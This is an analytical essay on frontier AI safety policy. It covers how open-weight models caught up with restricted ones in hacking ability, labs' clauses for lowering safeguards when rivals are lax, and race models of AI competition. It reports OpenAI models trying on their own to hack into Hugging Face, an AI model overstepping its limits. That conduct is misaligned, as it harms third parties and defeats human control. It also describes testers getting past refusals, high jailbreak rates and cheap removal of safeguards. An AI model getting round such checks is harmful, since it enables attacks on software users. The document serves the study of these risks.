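The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of the tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, although it may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

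Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3. It trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Yet Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 also refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios. Instead of using jailbreaks, someone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy for about $1,200, according to Vonk.

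### What a few months are worth

AISI calls the gap a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before everyone has similar ones. To illustrate its value with invented numbers, suppose important software contains 10,000 flaws that a Mythos-level model could exploit, and defenders with early access fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. The share they have fixed after t months is 1 − 2^(−t/2). The table compares this with a slower pace, where fixing half of the remaining flaws takes six months.

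| Lead over the first unrestricted model | Fixed if half go every two months | Fixed if half go every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 15% | 5% |
| 4 months | 75% | 37% |
| 7 months | 91% | 55% |
| 10 months | 97% | 69% |

At the faster rate, defenders remove 7,500 flaws in the first four months, about 1,600 in the next three and fewer than 600 in the three after that, so a lab doesn't need a long lead to do a lot of good. At the slower rate, nearly two-thirds of the flaws remain after four months, so getting defenders to work faster can matter as much as extending the restriction.

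The percentages make products look safer than they are, because an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw. If a product starts with five of these flaws, and each is equally likely to be fixed independently of the others, the chance that at least one remains is 76% after four months and 37% after seven. For a product with 20 flaws, the chance is still 84% after seven months.

Nobody knows how many exploitable flaws the world's software contains, so the true rate of progress in fixing them is also unknown. Fasano and colleagues report that the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000, but each one still needs a fix, which users then have to install. In the example, the number of new fixes declines from the start, but the number of disclosed flaws was still rising exponentially in October 2026, according to *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert, who writes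 about open models, thinks it will take a long time to level off. If so, defenders had probably not come close to fixing 75% of the flaws when GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview.

Fixing flaws also becomes more dangerous once an unrestricted model has caught up. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this on the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before users receive them in an update, and an attacker can study a fix to learn what was wrong. With only that public information, GLM-5.3 built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer in all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. This cost about $1,000 in computing per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

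The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on preparations and experiments, and similar attacks on Chrome failed after they had spent about as much again. The attacks on the newest Firefox versions also relied on a second, undisclosed flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Even so, a published fix gave an attacker with a free model enough information to develop an attack. When only vetted organizations had such a model, far fewer people could have used a fix to attack users who had not yet installed it.

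### Biology has no equivalent of a patch

A lab that keeps a dangerous biological ability restricted for five months leaves people about as vulnerable to infection as they were before, because the human body can't be updated the way software can. The first COVID-19 vaccines, the fastest comparable effort, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorizations in Western countries, which is longer than any lag AISI has measured for hacking. Scientists also knew which virus they were fighting, and nobody can know that about a pathogen an attacker hasn't yet made.

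Delay still has some value, because attackers can't use a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose an unrestricted model would raise the chance of a catastrophic attack by one percentage point a year. A five-month delay would avoid about 0.4 points of risk in total, but afterward the annual risk would be the same as without the delay. With hacking, by contrast, the flaws that defenders fix during those months stay fixed. For a lasting benefit in biology, governments and companies would have to use the time to build broader defenses, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, more monitoring for outbreaks, or stockpiles of protective equipment, and most of these take years.

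The lag may differ for biology, as AISI cautions that its results cover only hacking. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had already come close to a leading closed model in biology. On this evidence, restrictions on biology last no longer than those on hacking before an unrestricted model catches up, and the time gained is less useful.

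### Defenders without access

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the way Anthropic had released Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argued that advanced cyber-defense tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, rather than controlled by a few closed-model companies. Criminals may attack a hospital with two security staff, but such a hospital is unlikely to get a place on an allow-list.

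A July incident supports Z.ai's argument. OpenAI models tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders. The June export controls made no exception for defenders, so for two weeks even the organizations that Anthropic had vetted couldn't use Mythos 5.

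A small team can benefit from a restricted model without using it. If a Glasswing partner repairs a widely used browser or operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer, including the hospital. But those repairs don't help with the hospital's custom programs or a badly configured network, which nobody outside will inspect. For those, the hospital's staff need a capable model of their own, and as long as the restriction lasts, they can't look for their own mistakes with the best tools. Attackers can't use those tools either, unless they break the safeguards or already have access by other means.

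Z.ai's conduct suggests the two sides disagree mainly about how long to wait. Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and released the weights two weeks later, while Anthropic and OpenAI still require organizations to register for their strongest hacking models, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. At the faster rate in the example, two weeks would be enough to fix about 15% of the flaws.

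It is still uncertain whether the shorter wait has caused serious harm. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that by October 6, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. It also relays Lambert's view that this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence of safety, because victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. By the end of October, after a wave of critical flaws that commentators called "Black October", Lambert was openly asking whether that earlier view had been wrong. The security teams that respond to such emergencies were under strain, and Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working.

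## Clauses that let a lab lower its safeguards when a rival has

When GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in August 2026, anyone could download a model with hacking abilities much like those Anthropic had been restricting since April. A strict lab then has to decide whether to keep a safeguard that determined users can now avoid. Several labs have reserved the right to consider a rival's weaker safeguards when setting their own. Williams and colleagues found such language, explicit or implied, in at least six of the 13 safety frameworks they counted in October 2025. These clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what is already available.

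### Marginal risk and its baselines

Absolute risk is the total chance of harm, and marginal risk is the part a model adds to some baseline. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to have good data on the total, so labs often find it easier to estimate how much a new model changes it.

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the annual chance of an attack will be 2.1% once a lab releases its new model. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

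| Baseline | Chance of an attack under the baseline | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 1.1 points |
| The models of 2023 | 1.2% | 0.9 points |
| The lab's own previous model | 1.8% | 0.3 points |
| A rival's model that is already available | 2.0% | 0.1 points |

The danger to the public is the same in every row, but the marginal risk is eleven times as high in the top row as in the bottom one.

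A lab can use different baselines for different decisions. To decide whether a model meets its "High" threshold in biology, OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests comparing a model with the best models of 2023 for its threshold on new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Both companies have also written about comparing themselves with rivals when deciding how much protection a dangerous model needs.

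Other industries also use baselines, such as the European transport rule that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That rule holds newcomers to an established standard, whereas a comparison with a careless rival can lead a company to lower its own. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The closest precedent they mention is research on viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories, unlike AI labs, are under strict government oversight.

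### From an emergency exception to a general clause

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. The company might then loosen its restrictions, but it would consult government authorities first.

In October 2024 Anthropic added a much broader clause, which remained in the May 2025 version. It applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US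 government to regulate.

The rewrite of February 2026 reversed this approach. Until then, by GovAI's account of the original policy, Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. It now makes fewer commitments at the outset and adds to them if its rivals are careful. An appendix on competitors, which first appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), sets out when the added commitments apply. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

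Under the current text, Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two cases. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one rival is close behind and careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it hasn't committed to one.

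Uncertainty about rivals' conduct has the same effect, because Anthropic's promise binds it only if it has strong evidence that they are behaving well. OpenAI, by contrast, must confirm that a rival is lax before relaxing its own safeguards.

Anthropic's rewrite made its policy on existing biological safeguards firmer. The company now lists these safeguards among the plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and it promises not to weaken them. Under the 2024 clause, it could have weakened them because a rival was careless. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is much better than its own, if it can do so at a similar cost.

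OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no clause about rivals. In April 2025 the company added one, under the heading "Marginal risk", which says OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" ability and without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported criticism of the clause at the time. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version could keep, change or drop the clause.

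Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had no such language in its first framework either. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision: it may lower the level of security it recommends for protecting a model's weights from theft if the model is no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. Google DeepMind also still said that some safeguards would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection", which is close to the weakest-link claim.

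Under its February 2025 framework, Meta takes rivals into account earlier, when it decides whether a model is dangerous at all. Microsoft similarly measures how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with public research and "existing tools", which might include other companies' models.

### Whether a lab has used such a clause

No lab appears to have announced lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. OpenAI has promised to say so publicly if it does. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached its "Critical" level in hacking and needed stronger safeguards. This was the first time OpenAI had to apply that level, and it didn't use a rival as a reason to do less.

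Anthropic's current policy still treats a pace set by careless rivals as a future problem. The company must publish its reasoning about rivals only if it judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, so Anthropic had little need for such an argument then.

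On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had reached a different conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 alone in that model's safety report, dated the day before. The two statements are compatible. If Anthropic is about to build a "highly capable" model, it will have to decide whether its promises about competitors apply.

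Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei describes the company's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral", though he still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. So a lab that has reserved the right to consider its rivals can still hold back on its own, at least for a while.

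Outsiders can learn less about Meta, Microsoft and Amazon from the lack of announcements. If the availability of similar tools leads one of these companies to decide that a model isn't dangerous, the model never reaches the threshold. The company then has no safeguard to lower and nothing to announce.

### What a lab would have to establish

Before a lab lowers its safeguards, it has to show that the rival's model is past the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would add little risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that labs can show this reliably, and note that labs don't explain in their frameworks how they would try.

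**The rival's model is past the threshold.** Labs have trouble telling whether even their own models have crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, they may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. A lab that overestimates the rival's model will lower its safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist yet. Joint testing can help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models. The problem is much smaller with open-weight models, because anyone can test them.

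A lab can't easily tell whether a rival's safeguards are weaker than its own. The rival may keep some of them secret because describing them would help attackers, and watching how its model behaves won't reveal them all. Two companies can also get equally good protection by different methods. Labs have a motive to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their rivals', especially when a low rating for a rival would let them cut costs.

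Even a correct assessment of a rival's safeguards can quickly go out of date. The biology safeguards on both Grok and Gemini became stronger from one test to the next, so a lab that had lowered its own to match either model's would soon have had weaker safeguards than its rival.

These clauses assume that matching a rival's weaker safeguards would add little risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy referred to a "small" increase in risk and OpenAI's framework to one that isn't "meaningful", but neither company gave a number. The assumption holds for misuse only if dangerous users know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from having both. It is mostly false for harm to ordinary users and loss of control, because those risks add up across labs.

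The premise is most convincing for weight theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing another, so heavy security protects the owner's investment more than the public. The EU's Code of Practice appears to accept this comparison with open models for security measures. Williams and colleagues say it is less clear whether a company may use the same argument for other safeguards.

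All three premises have to be true. If a lab is 80% sure of the first, 80% sure of the second assuming the first is true, and 80% sure of the third assuming both are, it should be only about 51% sure of its conclusion (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Whether OpenAI's conditions would stop a chain of reductions

OpenAI's clause has more limits than Anthropic's 2024 version. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed. It would announce the adjustment, judge that this would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The full framework adds that OpenAI would share information to support its claim.

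If two labs both promise to stay more protective than the rival they are responding to, they can't keep undercutting each other. The stricter lab has to remain stricter than the looser one, and the looser one can't cite a stricter rival as a reason to relax. But both could still lower their safeguards most of the way to the level of a third lab that has made no such promise.

Suppose the safeguards of three labs stop 99%, 95% and 50% of dangerous requests, and the two strict labs respond to the lax one by relaxing to 60% and 55%. Both are still more protective than the lax lab. But if the safeguards fail independently, a user who tries a dangerous request at all three labs now gets it answered 84% of the time, up from 53%. If the lax lab had attracted customers by being permissive, it might also drop to 30% to stand out again, which would let the other two relax further.

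So the condition about overall risk is the one that should prevent the slide. A lab that took it seriously would refuse to go from 99% to 60% in this example. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met, presumably while under pressure from a competitor.

Public notice would give customers, researchers and legislators a chance to object. But other labs could cite the announcement as evidence that the baseline had moved. Malicious users might also learn from OpenAI's explanation that a lax model existed and that ChatGPT had become easier to misuse.

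Anthropic's current rules rely more on internal approval. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must both explicitly approve it. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. Anthropic must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

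Anthropic has also promised to admit when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, paraphrases this excuse as "you should see the other guy". The admission would make Anthropic's decision easier to criticize, but the rules would not prevent the company from going ahead.

### Two equal models under Meta's test

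Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". The first model with a dangerous ability can meet this test, but once a second model has the same ability, neither does, because the catastrophe could occur with the other.

Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models, and either model would be enough for a terrorist group to carry out an attack.

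| Models available | Is the attack possible? | Would it be possible without A's model? | Does A's model uniquely enable it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's only | Yes | No | Yes |
| A's and B's | Yes | Yes, with B's | No |

In the second row, B's model passes the test by the same reasoning, because the group could use A's instead. Each model passes because the other exists, even though the attack would be impossible if neither did. If both labs applied the test before release, each would have to hold back its model for as long as the other did. Once one lab released its model, perhaps because it had no such test, the other would be free to follow.

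Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, so the company may already avoid the problem. One way to do so would be to ask whether the attack would still be possible without this model and all others of similar ability. Meta would then treat its model as dangerous in both rows, and could consider separately whether withholding it would help.

Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis has a milder version of this flaw. It refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A lab acting alone may be unable to prevent a rival's model, but if two labs each treat the other's model as unavoidable, both have a reason to go ahead with models that they could have avoided together.

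### Ten small increases

A lab could assess its rivals perfectly and still contribute to a large increase in risk. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and labs make ten decisions in turn that each raise it by 5% of its current level. Each lab compares the risk just before and after its own decision and concludes that the increase is small. After ten decisions, the annual chance is about 1.63% (1% × 1.05¹⁰), which is 63% higher than at the start.

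| Decisions so far | Increase over the latest baseline | Increase over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 5% | 22% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 5% | 108% |

If the labs had used a fixed baseline and agreed to stop before the risk was 20% above its original level, they would have rejected the fourth decision. With a moving baseline, they never have to stop, and after 15 decisions the risk has more than doubled.

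Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up. A few months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had warned of "risk creep." Decisions that aren't about safeguards could have the same effect. Meta also weighs a model's benefits when deciding how to release a model below Meta's critical threshold, which could lead it to release more freely. Other labs might then treat that release as part of the baseline for their own decisions.

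A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. Nobody can observe how dangerous the world of 2026 would be with only the tools of 2021, so the danger has to be estimated, and the estimate gets less certain each year. A fixed baseline also doesn't measure how much one lab's choice matters. If rivals have caused the whole 63% increase, one lab's restraint may not reverse much of it. A lab therefore needs a recent baseline to estimate what its decision will add, and a fixed one to judge whether the total is still acceptable. Because the increases come from several companies, somebody also has to keep track of the total. Williams and colleagues think the gradual rise is especially plausible if no regulator or other body does so.

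### What a court might decide

A lab that lowers its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones could also face lawsuits. In many negligence cases, a victim has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The lab might argue that the attacker would otherwise have used another model.

Williams and colleagues explain the weakness of this defense with the example of a worker who spent a career in five asbestos mines, none of which provided protection. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, because the other four exposures were more than enough. If courts accepted that argument, nobody would be liable for an illness the five companies caused together. Some jurisdictions therefore drop the "but for" requirement when several parties contributed to a harm, and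 hold each of them liable.

The mining companies all exposed the same worker, so the analogy fits best when several models contributed to one person's injury, such as when somebody uses more than one tool to make sexual images of a person without their consent. It is weaker for a terrorist attack, because the terrorist is also responsible and investigators may never find out which models contributed. Williams and colleagues don't offer a full legal analysis, and the outcome would vary between jurisdictions.

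A lab that weakened its safeguards could also hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable, because it would have described the danger in its own framework and built protection against it. The public notice that OpenAI promises would be useful evidence for the victim's lawyers. This legal risk might discourage a lab from using its clause, or from admitting that it had.

### The case for keeping the clauses

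The main argument for these clauses is that a strict lab protects only the people who use its models. Safeguards cost money and can drive users away. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, increases the computing required by about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If users leave for a careless competitor, they may be less safe than if the strict lab had relaxed its safeguards a little and they had stayed.

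Suppose a strict lab has 100 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them, while a lax rival harms ten in a million. If the strict lab relaxes to three in a million and keeps all its users, 300 of them are harmed. If it stays strict and a fraction f of them move to the rival, 100 + 900f are harmed. Relaxing therefore harms fewer people if more than about 22% of the users would otherwise leave. If only 10% would leave, staying strict is clearly better, with 190 people harmed instead of 300.

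A lab's influence is also at stake. Anthropic argues that careful developers who fall behind lose the ability to do safety research. Amodei adds that a leading company has more power to pull others toward good practices, although a company that isn't in the lead still has some. Outsiders would find this argument hard to check, and almost any lab could use it to justify almost any compromise. Williams and colleagues point out that strictness can bring commercial benefits too, because a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff and protects the company if something goes wrong.

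Another, more practical defense of these clauses is that a lab under enough pressure may abandon an unconditional promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it gave up its commitment to pause regardless of what others did. If a company is going to consider its rivals anyway, the public is better off knowing the conditions in advance. OpenAI's clause at least commits it to announce a reduction and give evidence for it. Without the clause, OpenAI might make the same reduction quietly.

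These arguments for the clauses are strongest when the safeguard is a long pause in development, which could leave a lab behind the frontier, or expensive security around a model that has open-weight equivalents. They are much weaker when the safeguard is a filter against biological misuse, because most of the customers such filters drive away are honest people with harmless questions, and a lab can often win them back by reducing false alarms. Anthropic reduced false alarms for Claude Opus 5.5 without making the model much more permissive on dangerous questions.

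## Whether competition pulls safety policies down or up

A clause about rivals allows a lab to lower its safeguards, but the laxest lab will weaken the others' safeguards only if they also have a reason to use that clause. Competition can give them one, though it can also give them reasons to be stricter.

### A race between two labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known explanation of why careful labs might cut corners. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster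 at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward the rival.

Suppose two labs compete without knowing either lab's capability, with μ = 1 and e = 1, so that each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one lab cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Its AI now works only nine times out of ten, but its expected payoff still rises to 0.54. If the other lab makes the same cut, each again wins half the time, and each lab's expected payoff falls to 0.45.

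Both labs still have a reason to cut safety further, and they stop only at s = 0.5, where the added risk of another cut outweighs the better odds of winning. At that point each lab's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it was at the start, and the chance of a disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

With n teams, a small cut ε in safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, a gain worth s × e × ε/μ. The cut also adds ε/n to the team's risk. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), or teams choose complete safety if that formula gives more than 1.

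| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of ability (μ) | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 60% |

More teams and more hostility make the race more dangerous. A wider range of ability makes it safer, because cutting corners is then less likely to change who wins. Knowing more about rivals can also make the race more dangerous. If the two labs in the top row knew each other's abilities, the chance of a disaster would be 67%, because a leader with a close rival takes more risk.

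The model fits a lab that skips months of testing better than one that removes a biological filter. A filter uses computing power and annoys some customers, but it hardly slows research, and a lab that removes it can restore it later.

### What players did in an experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave this way. They recruited 338 people online and had them play a game in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A game lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

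Unsafe development put a player's own money at risk. A player who won or tied could lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows the expected payoffs under these rules in a nine-round game.

| How the pair plays | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
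|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe, payoff to each | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe, payoff to each | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One is unsafe once and the other never, payoff to the unsafe player | 109 | 103 | 99 |

In the two riskier groups, players did much better if both stayed safe than if neither did. But a single unsafe round against a safe opponent gave a lead of half a step, enough to take the whole prize. Players in every group often chose the unsafe option, even when it could lead to a 90% chance of losing everything.

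The two effects that Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted did not appear. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The result in the title comes from an analysis the researchers added afterward. Among pairs who had both just played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

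The opponent's last move was a better predictor of whether a player would choose unsafe development. Among players who had just played safe and were level with their opponent, the odds of choosing unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe than if the opponent had played safe. The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that companies copy one another than to the idea that they get reckless when they fall behind. Copying can also promote safety, since players were more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had chosen it.

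Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations may not be causal. Their experiment also had no group that played without a rival. Unsafe development paid more in every round whatever the opponent did, so some players might have chosen it even without competition.

### Three labs that share a danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much competition might speed up development. It models three equal labs from the time AI can do the engineering work of building AI until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe would wipe out what all three have at stake, but each lab considers only its own loss when deciding whether to speed up. Reaching the end of this period early also improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year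 lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Under a common rule designed to maximize their joint profit, the labs would accept another month of delay if it cut the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would accept the extra month only for a cut of about 8.3 points. Of this, 0.75 points come from impatience and from ignoring the other labs' losses, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance.

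The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The strength of the contest is also set so that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research. The model therefore can't show that real labs are racing this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, racing adds 21 percentage points to the risk, compared with 69 in the main case.

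The model's result about a single careful lab bears more directly on the claim that the laxest lab lowers everyone's standards. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, rather than speeding up to take its place. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. So in this model, one lab's restraint lowers the risk even though the others keep racing. But the model covers only the speed of research, and it has no users who could take a refused request to another lab.

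### Why a lab might copy a stricter rival

A lab can gain from being stricter if the people it competes for notice and care, as recruits do in Amodei's "Race to the Top". A reputation for safety helps less when outsiders can't judge the lab's practices, such as how it vets exempt customers.

Business customers want both more safety and fewer refusals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, gives examples of each. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and it tests each new Claude model before using it. But in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, Anthropic helped the agency work around the refusals. Large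 customers can therefore push labs toward both better security and looser filters.

The law of negligence also makes it risky to lag behind. Courts ask what a reasonable company would have done, and they treat common practice as only part of the answer. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. By the same reasoning, an AI lab can't excuse its carelessness by showing that its rivals are careless too. Each lab that adopts a safeguard also makes it harder for the others to argue that the safeguard is impractical.

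Copying a safeguard usually takes less work than inventing it. Anthropic published the design of its filters in early 2025, so a competitor could build something similar without repeating all of the research. A lab loses little by sharing such a design, because customers seldom choose a model for its biological filters.

Governments can also help pull safety policies up through what the political scientist David Vogel called the California effect. American law allowed California to set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers didn't want to lose such a large market, so they built cleaner cars for it, and other states later adopted California's limits. Once a company has paid to meet a strict rule, it has less reason to oppose the same rule elsewhere, and may support it because complying would cost less prepared rivals more.

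Strict rules in one place affect users elsewhere most when making one version of a product for everyone costs less than making several. This is true of the tests a lab runs before release, because a lab usually trains one model for the whole world. California's requirement to publish a safety framework and the EU's rules could therefore influence how labs treat users in other places. The effect is weaker for filters, because a company can run different ones for different countries on its own servers.

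### How frameworks and biological filters spread

The record since 2023 contains a good deal of upward movement.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its own |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes one, and sixteen companies promise to do so at the Seoul summit |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework |
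| May 2025 | Anthropic turns on its strongest biological filters with Claude Opus 4 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Agent with layered biological safeguards |
| August 2025 | xAI, now SpaceXAI, sets a limit on how many restricted questions its models may answer |
| December 2025 | METR counts twelve published frameworks |

The laxest lab does not always set the standard. Anthropic kept its filters in 2025, when most of its competitors had nothing comparable, and several of them later followed, at least partly, including Google with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Z.ai with GLM-5.3.

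Still, the dates don't prove that anyone copied Anthropic. By mid-2025 several labs had models that might help a novice make a biological weapon, so each could have reached the same conclusion from its own tests. The Seoul promise and the prospect of legislation gave companies other reasons to publish a framework. Some safeguards and commitments also weakened. Grok 4.7 refused fewer dangerous biological questions in November 2026 than a month earlier, and Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause in the same revision that made its biological safeguards firmer.

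That revision fits the theory fairly well, since competition should weaken a costly commitment such as a pause much faster than it weakens a cheap filter.

### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

A limit can also cost a lab money if one very large customer objects to it. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The department had been using Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but refused to drop those two.

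According to the court, Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do with surveillance data. It offered to help the department move to another supplier, and said it had never objected to any particular military operation.

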